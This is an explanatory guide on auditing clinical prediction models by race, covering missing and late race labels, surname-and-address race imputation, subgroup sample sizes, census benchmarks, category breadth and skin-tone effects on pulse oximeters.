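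| Group | Patients | No race label | Missing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hospital | 8,000 | 800 | 10% |
| Emergency centre | 4,000 | 1,600 | 40% |
| 2023 | 6,000 | 600 | 10% |
| 2024 | 6,000 | 1,800 | 30% |
| Hispanic | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Not Hispanic | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |
| Ethnicity missing | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Died within a year | 720 | 288 | 40% |
| Survived | 11,280 | 2,112 | 19% |

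The jump in 2024 could come from new software or a failed transfer, and splitting each year's data by site would show where it began. Half of the Hispanic patients have no recorded race, which suggests the form offered them no fitting option. The last two rows show the most serious problem for this model. Race is missing for 40% of the deaths, possibly because the sickest patients could not answer questions when they arrived, so a subgroup audit of the share of deaths the model catches would leave those deaths out.

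A table like this can't explain a pattern, so the developer also has to talk to the people who register patients. El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the empty cell*, argue that health data are essentially never missing at random, and that what is really missing is the context in which staff collected them. For example, night staff in intensive care may skip a blood sugar test if they would need an interpreter to explain it. They cite a study of almost 25,000 intensive care patients in which English speakers had 8% more blood sugar measurements than other patients. Some people never reach the file. Black Americans whose hearts stop outside hospital are less likely to be resuscitated and taken to one, and counting blanks misses patients who have no row.

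Their criticism of standard statistics is too broad. The "missing at random" assumption allows missing values to depend on the clinic, the language or the time of night, as long as the file records them. Collecting more context therefore makes the standard methods more reliable. Their argument is much stronger for causes that nobody recorded and for people missing from the file entirely, because no method can recover either from the file alone.

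### What happens when developers drop incomplete records

The simplest response to missing data is to keep only the patients whose records are complete. Acitores Cortina and colleagues tested 19 such filters, one at a time, on four datasets with nearly 12 million patients in total. Some filters required an address, a diagnosis or a prescription, and others required a minimum length of time in the records.

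Filtering for patients with at least one medication left 33% of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 35% at Columbia. Filtering for six years of records left 18% and 44%, respectively. At both centres, the filters removed a larger share of patients of unknown race than of any other group, which suggests that records missing race often contain little other data.

The filters also removed patients of known race at unequal rates. At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. At Columbia, American Indian patients had the largest share removed under 18 of the 19 filters, usually followed by Black patients. Statistical tests can detect very small differences in a dataset this large, so these counts show that the bias is consistent but not how large it is.

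Losses were more even in All of Us, an American research programme that deliberately recruits people from under-represented groups. Most filters hardly changed the mix of patients. But requiring even one week of records left less than 2% of participants, so these results don't show that long observation periods are harmless.

People with little access to care have short records, so a completeness filter can remove the patients an audit most needs to include. Such filters also favour sick patients, who see doctors more often. Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend using only necessary filters and publishing the size of each racial group before and after each filter.

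### Race labels that arrive late

Race is sometimes missing from a record only because it arrives late. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied 5.3 million adults at more than 1,000 American primary care practices, all of whom eventually had a race on file. It arrived late for 73% of them, and for more than half it took at least 60 days. The dates show when the information reached a national registry, so part of the delay may come from slow data transfer rather than from practices asking patients late, but both affect a developer who trains on registry data.

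To measure the effect of missing race labels, researchers used the health outcomes of 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018. At the end of that quarter, 59% of the patients had a race label. The researchers recalculated each group's results as more labels arrived, keeping the outcomes fixed. The early rates were wrong by an average of 2.15 percentage points. The early estimate of the share of Hispanic patients who had received a standard diabetes blood test was 5.56 points too low.

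Errors were larger for smaller populations. Of the rates for individual practices, 13% were wrong by more than 10 points. In Arkansas, the gap in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients was almost zero in the early data but more than 5 points in the later data.

Patients whose labels arrived late were older, sicker and more likely to be White. This seems to conflict with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that White patients with no label had little diabetes, especially as both teams used the same registry. A likely explanation is that sick patients keep coming back until somebody records their race, while healthy patients who come once stay unlabeled. In that case, a recent file would lack labels for both groups, and an older file mostly for the healthy ones. A developer should save the date of each label and repeat the audit as more arrive. Three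 years after the quarter, 99.85% of the patients in the 2018 comparison had a label.

### How surname and address produce an estimate

When waiting is not practical, the most common method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula. The probability of a race, given a surname and a place, is proportional to:

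P(race given surname) × P(place given race)

Suppose that 60% of people with a patient's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. The patient lives in a block that holds 0.01% of the country's group A members and 0.04% of its group B members.

1. For A, multiply 0.60 × 0.0001 = 0.00006.
2. For B, multiply 0.40 × 0.0004 = 0.00016.
3. Add the two results: 0.00022.
4. Divide each result by the sum. A gets 0.00006 ÷ 0.00022, or 27%, and B gets 73%.

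Based on the surname alone, group A was more likely, but adding the address made group B more likely because members of B are four times as likely as members of A to live in that block.

The formula needs the share of each group that lives in the block, which is easy to confuse with the block's racial mix. If A has 1 million members and B has 250,000, the block contains 100 of each. Using this 50–50 mix in the formula would give 60% for A, as if the address were ignored. The surname figures already reflect A's larger size, so using the block's mix would count that size twice.

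The surname figures come from the census. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) covers 156,621 surnames and 53,615 first names, each occurring at least 100 times. BIFSG, an extension of the method, also uses first names. If 0.2% of A and 0.1% of B have the patient's first name, multiplying the results of steps 1 and 2 by those shares raises the probability of A from 27% to 43%.

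BISG, which estimates race from surname and location, assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. Xin and colleagues note that this is often false, because relatives with the same surname live near each other. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) reports that estimates can be accurate for a whole state but are often far off for small areas and small groups.

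Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, had language models guess ethnicity from the names of voters in Florida and North Carolina. On samples with equal numbers from each group, the best result was 84.7% correct, compared with 68.2% for BISG. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* compares four statistical methods on the records of 5,309 children in Atlanta. The best method was 84% accurate for race, but performance was worst for Hispanic children and those in the "Other" category.

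### Who gets the wrong estimate

Xin and colleagues used BIFSG to assign 1.85 million North Carolina voters to their likeliest category and compared the results with self-report. These figures follow from their counts:

| Self-reported category | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 86% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% |
| Black | 65% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 13% | 20% |

The method labelled 140,072 of 433,825 Black voters as White. Xin and colleagues give 73.9% as the "accuracy" for Black voters, but that is the positive predictive value (PPV), which doesn't count the third of Black voters whom the method put in another category.

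As Dasanaike points out, BISG also tends to misclassify members of minorities as White if they live in wealthier neighbourhoods. The patients it labels as Black are therefore likely to be poorer, on average, than Black patients as a whole.

Estimating race from surnames can also fail when a woman takes her husband's surname. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested BIFSG on voters in six states. It was right for 55.2% of Asian women and 64.8% of Asian men, and for 79.0% of Hispanic women and 85.8% of Hispanic men. Some of the worst results were for women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race. In this group, using the earlier surname instead of the current one raised accuracy from 10.9% to 50.6% for Hispanic women and from 13.5% to 40.1% for Asian women. These errors matter for maternity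 data because many of the patients are married women. Cancer registries already use maiden names where they have them, and hospitals that store former names can do the same.

The estimates are also weak for American Indian and multiracial patients. For this reason, *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* omits its results for both groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of datasets that assigned race in various ways, including imputation. The study found that over 80% of self-reported American Indian and Alaska Native people had the wrong label.

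Published accuracy figures can make the method look better than it is. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites C-statistics of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups. A C-statistic of 0.93 for Black people means that the method gives a randomly chosen Black person a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen person who is not Black 93% of the time, not that 93% of the labels are right.

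### Why probabilities differ from labels

The patient in the worked example has a 27% chance of belonging to A and a 73% chance of belonging to B. If 100 patients share this patient's surname and block, the probabilities add up to an expected 27 members of A and 73 of B. Assigning each patient to the most likely category would instead put all 100 in B and none in A.

A subgroup audit can also use the probabilities that a patient belongs to each racial group. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, count each patient towards every group in proportion to the probability of belonging to it. Suppose three patients died, and their probabilities of belonging to group A are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If the model flagged the first and third patients, the share of group A's deaths that it flagged is (0.9 + 0.2) ÷ (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2), or 69%.

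According to *ℓBISG* (2026), which proposes a version of the method for places without detailed name tables, probabilities allow unbiased estimates of group gaps, while fixed labels can add bias. The estimates are unbiased only under certain assumptions. Suppose that 10 of the 27 members of A and 7 of the 73 members of B die among the 100 patients above. The true death rates are 37% and 10%. But all 100 patients have the same probabilities, so each death counts as 0.27 of a death in A and 0.73 in B, and both estimated rates are 17%. The calculation misses the gap because it cannot detect differences between people who share a name and an address.

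Gosciak and colleagues tested estimated race probabilities using race labels that were recorded late. On average, BIFSG made the estimated rates for each group more accurate for all six health outcomes, but it significantly improved estimates of the gaps between groups for only three. It often overestimated rates for minority groups. Correcting an audit for such errors requires information about how the errors relate to the outcome.

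### Race predicted from scans and notes

Models can also estimate race from medical images with high accuracy, as Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) summarises later work, which found that models can do this across several types of scan and equipment, although clinicians cannot tell a patient's race from the same chest X-rays. No single part of the image accounts for the models' predictions. Burns and colleagues could identify race using only the number of pixels in each shade of grey.

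Some of the signal comes from how hospitals take the images, and the angle of a chest X-ray contributes a lot. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models that predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound, even at other hospitals. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well to other hospitals, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. For *RadDiff* (2026), researchers compared chest X-rays from patients whom a model had confidently classified as White or Asian. They found differences in how often the scans were normal and concluded that the model relied mostly on non-biological cues. That conclusion is plausible, but a difference between two sets of images does not prove that the model used it.

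In other cases, physical traits may help models predict race. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) describes earlier work on skin samples in which race remained predictable after controls for disease. Part of the signal came from the outer layer of the skin, possibly from pigment. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Measurement error may be one reason, since the finger clip that measures blood oxygen is less accurate on dark skin and can read too high.

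Language models can infer a patient's race from text. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) identifies internal features of two language models that predict a patient's race from hospital notes. In an example from *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2024), a model inferred that a patient was African American from words such as "ain't" and from the patient's frustration and anger about a leaking apartment. That inference is a stereotype, and a developer should not store it as data. When a note explicitly states a patient's race, the model doesn't have to guess, but the statement usually comes from the doctor rather than the patient.

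Deleting the race column does not remove all information about race from a file. However, a diagnostic model may be able to detect race and still base its diagnosis on other things.

### Arguments for and against filling the gaps

The main argument for estimating race is that the alternative is often no audit. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* uses data from a large Massachusetts insurer that had self-reported race for only 19% of members. Without estimates, researchers would have learned nothing about the other 81%. Estimates can also expose bad records. Ouyang and colleagues suggest comparing estimates with a practice's own labels, which would reveal a practice that never records anyone as Hispanic.

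One objection to estimating race is that it can make an audit circular. BISG uses the patient's neighbourhood, so if care is slower in some neighbourhoods, a gap between estimated racial groups may partly be a gap between places. The problem is worse for images. Suppose a model misses more cases of pneumonia on scans from portable machines, and a race predictor also relies on signs of a portable machine. A difference between machines would then appear in the audit as a racial gap. A developer should therefore not audit an image model with race labels predicted from the same images.

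A second objection is that a patient who declined to state a race did not consent to having software guess it. This is a strong reason not to store an estimate in that patient's record. It is a weaker reason not to include the patient in an anonymous group total, and leaving out everyone who declined could distort the audit. Whoever governs the data should decide, and the developer should count these patients separately either way.

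Estimates can also encourage people to think of race as a fact about the body. A model that predicts race from a scan learns which images tend to go with which answers on a form, so its prediction doesn't establish how the patient identifies. Gosciak and colleagues accept that imputation may reinforce racial categories, but point out that disparities may be impossible to detect without any race data. They also stress that using race to measure disparities does not justify using it in decisions about individual patients.

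### When to use an estimate and how to flag it

Estimated race is reasonable for comparing large groups when self-reported race is missing. It should not go into a patient's chart, guide treatment or serve as a model input. It is also unsuitable for small groups that the method identifies poorly, such as American Indian patients, or has no category for, such as Middle Eastern patients.

A developer should first look for the patient's own answer. *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation* describes how researchers did this for HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance. If people had stated their race in another year, the researchers used the answer from the closest year. They estimated probabilities only for the rest, then adjusted them to match the racial mix of people who had answered. That adjustment can make the estimates worse if the people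 who didn't answer have a different racial mix, as in Ouyang and colleagues' data.

Before relying on the estimates, the developer should run the estimation method on patients who have reported their race and check the errors by race and by sex. The audit should then give two sets of results, one from self-reports alone and one that includes the estimates. If the two sets disagree, the developer needs more self-reports before drawing a conclusion.

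The estimates belong in their own columns, so that nobody can mistake them for answers. For the patient in the worked example, the file could contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recorded race | Blank |
| Reason for blank | Not asked |
| Estimated probabilities | A 0.27, B 0.73 |
| Method | BISG, with software version |
| Reference data | 2020 census surnames and block data |
| Date of estimate | June 3, 2026 |
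| Permitted use | Group totals only |

If the patient later reports their race, the answer goes into the recorded race field and replaces the estimate in all future audits. The old probabilities should stay on file with their date, so they can be compared with the answer to measure the method's error for a patient whose race was missing.

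## Whether each racial category is adequately represented

Once a developer knows where the race labels came from and has dealt with missing ones, the next step is to count the patients in each category to help check whether the dataset is representative and adequate. A dataset is representative if each group's share of it matches the group's share of a reference population, such as the residents of a city. It is adequate for a group if it has enough patients from that group, and enough outcome events such as deaths among them, to train a model and measure how well it works for them.

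Developers often merge the two tests, but a dataset can pass either one and fail the other. Here are two invented datasets for a model that predicts death within a year:

| | City hospital | National insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| American Indian share of the reference population | 2% | 2% |
| American Indian share of the dataset | 2% | 0.5% |
| American Indian patients | 200 | 50,000 |
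| Deaths among them, at 4% | 8 | 2,000 |

The hospital's file is representative, but 8 deaths are too few to judge a model. The insurer's file has only a quarter of the expected share of American Indian patients, but its 2,000 deaths are plenty for an audit.

The insurer's low share is still a problem. If training minimises the average error, predicting correctly for 0.5% of patients barely reduces it. The missing patients may also differ from those in the file, most obviously in having no insurance. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that when data misrepresent the target population, a model can predict well within the data but fail outside it, and that these failures can affect particular groups.

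The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which estimate cardiovascular disease risk without using race, are a real example of the insurer's situation. Asian people made up 3% of the development data but 6% of the US population (Yan, Bacong et al., 2025, *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*). That 3% was 83,602 people, so even if only 1% of them developed cardiovascular disease, there would be 836 cases to study.

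### Choosing the reference population

A simple ratio measures representativeness:

representation ratio = group's share of the dataset ÷ group's share of the reference population

A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of the data matches its share of the population. For Asian people in the PREVENT data, the ratio was 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. Yan and colleagues tested the equations on patients of Sutter Health, a Northern California health system, where 22.5% of the patients were Asian. Compared with the national population, that is a ratio of 3.75. But because Sutter serves only part of the country, this ratio doesn't show whether its Asian patients are over-represented compared with the local population.

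For a model of one disease, the local population can also be the wrong reference. Suppose American Indian people make up 6% of the adults near a hospital and have diabetes at twice the rate of everyone else. Their share of the people with diabetes is (0.06 × 2) ÷ (0.06 × 2 + 0.94), or 11%. A diabetes dataset that is 6% American Indian matches the local population but has about half the American Indian patients it should. Diagnosed patients are an imperfect reference too, because a group with poor access to doctors will have more undiagnosed disease.

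The best main reference for judging representation is the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. The local population is a useful second check because it can reveal people who never reach the hospital. If American Indian people are 6% of residents but 2% of patients, a training file that is 2% American Indian matches the hospital's patients, and the gap appears only when the file is compared with the local population.

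A benchmark can also change because the census measures race differently, even if the patients stay the same. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the share of Americans with two or more races rose from 2.9% in the 2010 census to 10.2% in 2020. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) attributes a substantial part of the increase to changes in the question's format and in how the Census Bureau captured and coded the answers. A dataset that is 3% multiracial has a ratio of 1.03 against the 2010 figure and 0.29 against the 2020 figure. The developer should therefore note the benchmark's year and count multiracial patients by the same rule in the dataset and the benchmark.

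### The proposal to drop race from the 2030 census

Most American population benchmarks come from the census or from estimates based on it. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed removing questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, which would end a practice dating from the first count in 1790.

The bureau has not yet issued a final rule on the proposal. The comment period closed on November 2, 2026, after an extension. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports nearly 150,000 comments, most of them opposed, although 45 House Republicans wrote in support. People who comment on a federal rule are not a representative sample of the public, so these numbers reflect the strength of organised opposition more than general opinion. According to Wang's report on Michigan Public, the administration must send Congress the 2030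 question topics by April 1, 2027. Congress has final authority over the census, and a new president could reverse the plan in 2029.

The Census Bureau argues in its proposal, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), that the count exists to divide seats among the states and "should be colorblind". It calls race an immaterial personal characteristic that should not distort the count. According to Contreras, the bureau also expects a shorter form to encourage more people to respond, and says existing government records reduce the need to ask some questions.

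Civil rights advocates object that relying on records would let the government determine people's race instead of asking them. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, told the bureau that the whole package would worsen the undercount of Latino residents and make them less visible. The Federation of American Scientists points out that health statistics need census counts as denominators. In 2023, heart disease killed about 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 White Americans, but the death rate was 21% higher among Black Americans. Calculating those rates requires the size of each population.

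The bureau's best answer to the denominator objection is that it would still ask about race in the American Community Survey (ACS), a large continuing survey, but the ACS covers only a sample of households. In *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (Axios, 2026), Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional census official, says that the census is the benchmark for all other samples and that ACS race data are too coarse for enforcing civil rights laws. The ACS could also lose detail because of a new ban on adding random noise to published statistics. *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) explains that this technique protects people's privacy and has often been the only way to release detailed ACS data.

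If the rule takes effect, developers will still have the 2020 counts, but these will become increasingly out of date. The ACS could probably supply national and state benchmarks. Benchmarks for a single neighbourhood or a small group would lose the most accuracy, as would estimates of race from surname and address, which rely on data about where each group lives. If the bureau replaced the missing data with government records, a hospital would be comparing its patients' own answers with labels that someone else may have assigned.

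None of this would affect the test of adequacy, which requires only the patients and events in the file.

### How many events a group needs

The formula for the size of a validation survey also gives the number of events needed to measure a model's sensitivity, such as the share of deaths it catches. Suppose a developer expects a sensitivity of 80% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points:

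1. The group needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05², or about 246 deaths.
2. If 4% of patients die, 246 deaths require 246 ÷ 0.04, or 6,150 patients.
3. If the group makes up 1% of the data, 6,150 patients require 6,150 ÷ 0.01, or 615,000 records.

Those are the records needed for testing alone. A developer who trains on 80% of the data and tests on the remaining 20% needs about 3.1 million records in total. If poor race labels identify only 35% of a group's members, as the VA's old labels did for Asian and Pacific Islander veterans, the test data must be nearly three times as large.

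The same formula can be rearranged to give the margin of error for a group of a given size. The patient and event counts below are from Yan and colleagues, and the last column is for a hypothetical model that catches 80% of events in every group.

| Group | Patients | Cardiovascular events | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 193,337 | 15,274 | ±0.6 |
| Asian, all | 81,424 | 2,606 | ±1.5 |
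| Chinese | 24,313 | 729 | ±2.9 |
| Asian Indian | 25,182 | 579 | ±3.3 |
| Korean | 2,369 | 71 | ±9.3 |
| Vietnamese | 2,369 | 69 | ±9.4 |
| Puerto Rican | 861 | 44 | ±11.8 |

Only 69 of the more than 2,000 Vietnamese patients had an event. False alarms are much easier to measure than missed events because most patients have no event. In the example, 5,904 of the 6,150 patients survive. If the model correctly leaves 90% of those survivors unflagged, the margin of error for that figure is only 0.8 percentage points.

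Comparing a model's sensitivity in two groups takes more data than measuring it in one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% in one group to 75% in another, a developer needs about 1,090 events in each group, or roughly 27,000 patients per group at 4% incidence. Finding no significant difference in an audit of 60 events therefore doesn't show that the model works equally well in both groups.

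The developer should also count patients rather than records, because five records from one person contain less information than one record from each of five people. *From prediction to practice*, a study of models that predict organ damage from chemotherapy, has one record for each treatment cycle, so a patient with five cycles appears five times.

Sample sizes shrink even faster when an audit combines race with age and sex. In one dataset in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), those three characteristics produced 32 subgroups. Eight had fewer than 10 observations, and nearly half had fewer than 25. The paper proposes a regression that estimates performance in a small subgroup partly from larger ones that share some of its characteristics. For example, the estimate for older Black women can draw on results for older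 women and for Black patients generally. This can make the estimate much steadier, but it can also understate a failure specific to older Black women, because the estimate relies partly on people who don't experience that failure.

No comparable formula gives the number of patients needed for training, because that depends on the model and on how much the group differs from everyone else. A developer can instead train the model on a quarter, half and then all of the group's data, and test each version on the same patients. If performance for the group still improves between half and all of the data, more data would probably help.

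### What broad categories hide

A category can have enough patients and still be too broad to be useful. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues found that coarse race groups in American health data can mask important disparities among more specific populations (*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, 2023, as summarised in *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs*, 2025).

In a study by Yan and colleagues, the category "Asian" hid differences in how well equations predicted patients' risk. The study used a calibration slope, which compares predicted with observed risk across patients from low to high risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the equations overestimate risk. The slope was 0.84 for all Asian patients together, but 0.99 for Asian Indian patients, a large subgroup, and 0.73 for Chinese patients. Someone who saw only the pooled slope would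 conclude that the equations moderately overestimated risk for all Asian patients, when they were almost perfectly calibrated for Asian Indian patients and clearly overestimated risk for Chinese patients. Slopes varied by 0.26 among the Asian subgroups, not much less than the 0.34 between the highest and lowest of the main racial groups.

Yan and colleagues conclude that PREVENT predicts accurately across Asian and Hispanic populations. This is fair for how well the equations rank patients by risk, but it overstates how well they are calibrated. Doctors use these estimates to decide who might benefit from preventive drugs, so a consistent overestimate could lead to unnecessary treatment for Chinese patients.

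The populations grouped as "Asian" also differ in their rates of disease. In the Sutter data, 19.3% of Filipino patients had type 2 diabetes, compared with 7.4% of Chinese patients. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) reports smaller differences in a national survey of 25,500 Asian adults, with diabetes rates of 11.2% among Asian Indian respondents and 9.0% overall. Two datasets with the same number of "Asian" patients can therefore have very different rates of disease, depending on which populations they include.

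Finer categories don't always produce a better model. *From prediction to practice* compared a model trained on specific groups, including individual ethnicities, with one trained on wider groups. Overall performance was nearly identical, but the detailed model did better for female patients and for Indian and Pakistani patients, while the broader model did better for male and older patients. *The association of medical mistrust, clinical trial knowledge* acknowledges that splitting groups also makes individuals easier to identify, but argues that the results are more valid. A sensible compromise is to store the detailed answers, analyse them wherever the counts allow, and publish a broader grouping when a small cell might identify someone.

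An "Other" category can pass a sample-size check without representing any actual community. Yan and colleagues combined American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients in this category with patients who had chosen "Other" themselves. It had 754 events, about three times the 246 in the earlier calculation. But its calibration slope of 1.14 is an average over people with little in common, and another hospital's "Other" category would contain a different mix of patients. *Heart Failure Among Asian American Subpopulations* reports that earlier research often overlooked Asian and Pacific Islander patients or labelled them "other" because sources such as the Framingham Heart Study and the Cardiovascular Health Study included so few of them.

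The number of patients in each racial category depends on how the developer counts multiracial patients. *Unmasking Suicidal Ideation for Asian American, Native Hawaiian, and Pacific Islander Youths* compares a single "multiethnic" category with an approach that counts every identity a teenager reports. Counting every identity is usually better for an audit because it keeps a patient who is Black and White in the results for Black patients. But the groups then overlap, so the developer can't compare them with statistical tests that assume each patient belongs to only one group. The model may also perform differently for Black patients who report one race and those who report several, which is worth checking.

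Counting patients under every race they report makes the most difference for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, because so many of them report more than one. Even then, a dataset can have far too few of these patients for rare outcomes. The Federation of American Scientists gives their overdose death rate as 65 per 100,000 adults, nearly double that of White adults. At that rate, a dataset would need about 378,000 American Indian and Alaska Native adults to include 246 deaths in a year. Data handling can also cause low counts, as in a merged COVID-19 database that hid many of these patients' records.

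### When skin tone matters more than race

Sometimes the characteristic to count is skin color rather than race. Pulse oximeters, for example, can overestimate blood oxygen in people with dark skin. These finger clips shine red and infrared light through the finger and estimate the oxygen level from how much of each the blood absorbs. Manufacturers calibrate this estimate against blood samples from volunteers. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, so a calibration that suits light skin can be wrong for dark skin.

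Were and colleagues attribute pulse oximeters' worse performance for Black patients largely to reliance on data from mostly White patients. But recruiting more Black volunteers would solve the problem only if those volunteers had dark skin. Black people vary widely in skin tone, as do people in the "Asian" and "Hispanic" categories. A study could match the national population on race yet include almost nobody with very dark skin, and many of the patients most at risk of a false reading could be Indian.

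US regulators have moved towards measuring skin tone itself. In 2013, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance recommended testing pulse oximeters on at least 10 volunteers, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Two people are too few to show how accurate a device is on dark skin, even if they make up a fifth of the sample. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would raise the minimum to 150 volunteers and assess their skin tone with a colour scale and an optical measurement. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, and it doesn't correct readings from older devices that are already in health records.

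A developer whose model uses oxygen readings or photographs of skin should check whether skin tone was recorded. Race is a weak substitute for skin tone, so an audit that finds no gap between racial groups can't rule out a gap by skin tone.

### Does more data from a group improve performance for it?

The argument for collecting more data is that a model needs examples from a group to learn whether a disease looks different or a blood test has a different meaning in that group. With few examples, it will mostly learn the pattern in the larger groups. Pulse oximeters support this argument, as long as "group" means people with dark skin rather than a racial category. More data also helps with testing, because the margin of error shrinks as the number of events grows.

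PREVENT did not consistently perform better for groups with a larger share of the development data. Hispanic people were 5% of that data and 19% of the US population, a ratio of about 0.26, lower than the ratio for Asian people. The slope for Hispanic patients at Sutter was still 1.02, the best of any main group. White people were the largest group in the development data, but their slope was 1.18, which means the equations underestimated their risk. The equations also ranked Asian patients by risk more accurately than White patients, with C-statistics of 0.83 and 0.79.

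The PREVENT results come from only one model in one health system, and Yan and colleagues had to exclude 339,715 patients with missing information. The groups also differ in age: Asian patients were 48 on average and White patients 56, which can affect the C-statistic even if the model treats both groups equally well. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* explores weighting patients to remove such differences before comparing groups. The PREVENT results show that a group's share of the data is not enough to tell whether a model performs well for that group, but they do not show that extra data is useless.

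Adding more patients also can't correct a flaw that every record shares. If the outcome label is medical spending, for example, a model trained on a million more records will learn the same mistake more precisely. Sometimes adding more information about each patient helps instead. Were and colleagues cite work by Segar and colleagues in which predictions of death in hospital improved for Black patients after the researchers added information such as income, education and location.

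A developer should collect more data if the learning test described above shows that performance is still rising, or if the group has too few events for an audit. If performance has levelled off but is still poor, the developer should first examine the outcome label and the model's inputs.

### Remedies for small groups

| Remedy | Effect on training | Effect on testing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
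| Collect more data | Adds real information | Narrows the margin of error | Cost, and new sites may use different race codes |
| Reweight the group | Makes the model pay more for errors in it | None for the group's own result | Overfitting to a few patients |
| Generate synthetic patients | May help | None; testing needs real patients | Copies or exaggerates flaws in the real data |
| Merge categories | Allows one model for a larger group | Narrows the margin, but for a different group | Hides differences inside the merged group |
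| Limit the claim | None | None | The group may go without a useful tool |

Collecting more data is the only remedy in the table that adds real patients from the group, but one institution often can't collect enough. The invented city hospital had 8 deaths among its American Indian patients, so a dataset with 246 such deaths would need about 31 hospitals of the same size. Regional or national partnerships are more realistic, especially with health systems that already serve many people from the group.

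Reweighting is easy but adds no new information, so it can't help with an audit. Counting each of the hospital's 200 American Indian patients as three changes neither the share of the group's deaths that the model catches nor the uncertainty of that estimate, because both still depend on the same 8 deaths.

Synthetic patients are artificial records that software generates to resemble real ones. *Improving Equity in Health Modeling with GPT4-Turbo Generated Synthetic Data* (2024) tests a language model as the generator. Were and colleagues think synthetic data might improve both fairness and accuracy, but warn that badly generated records can widen the performance gaps in real data. Software trained on the same 200 patients has no direct evidence about the American Indian patients who are missing. It may have learned something useful from other datasets, or it may have learned stereotypes.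 Only a test on real patients can show which, and a small group has few patients to set aside for testing.

Merging racial categories is reasonable when the groups have similar outcome rates and the model makes similar errors in each. Developers may be unable to check either condition for very small groups, so the merged category's name should list the groups it contains. "American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients" is clumsy, but unlike "Other", it doesn't suggest a single population. Developers should also keep the original categories in the file so that someone with more data can separate the groups later.

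If none of these remedies is enough, the developer should limit the claim. Suppose the model predicted 7 of the 8 deaths among the hospital's American Indian patients. Reporting a sensitivity of 88% alone would be misleading, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to nearly 100%. Omitting the group would be worse, because readers might assume that the overall figure applies to it. The developer should report both counts and the interval, and state that the model's performance for American Indian patients is unknown. A hospital can then decide whether to use the model for them with closer supervision or wait for more evidence. Waiting can also harm patients if the model would have predicted deaths that doctors miss.

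## Checking race labels and measuring what their errors do

A category can have enough patients for an audit and still contain many people who don't belong in it. A validation survey is the best way to find these errors, but it takes time, and some patients in an old file will have moved or died. Before contacting anyone, a developer can compare each patient's labels across visits, compare the file with other records, and search for impossible values. None of these checks can prove that a label is correct, because two records can share the same mistake.

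### Comparing one patient's labels across visits

Many hospitals record race again at each visit, so returning patients' existing records can be used to check whether the labels are consistent. In *The reliability of racial classifications in hospital discharge abstract data*, Blustein (1994) compared the race labels of 767 heart patients in New York State who had been admitted to hospital twice. The two labels matched for 93.7% of them.

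Newer datasets are much larger. Salhi, Macy and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity*, looked at people who had made at least two emergency department visits within the same Michigan hospital or health system in three years. The labels conflicted for 1.7% of 403,587 adults and 7.0% of 121,839 children. Adults first recorded as White accounted for the largest share of adult conflicts only because most of the adults were White. Dividing the conflicts by the size of each category gives rates of about 0.8% for adults first recorded as White, 15% for "Other" and 38% for multiracial.

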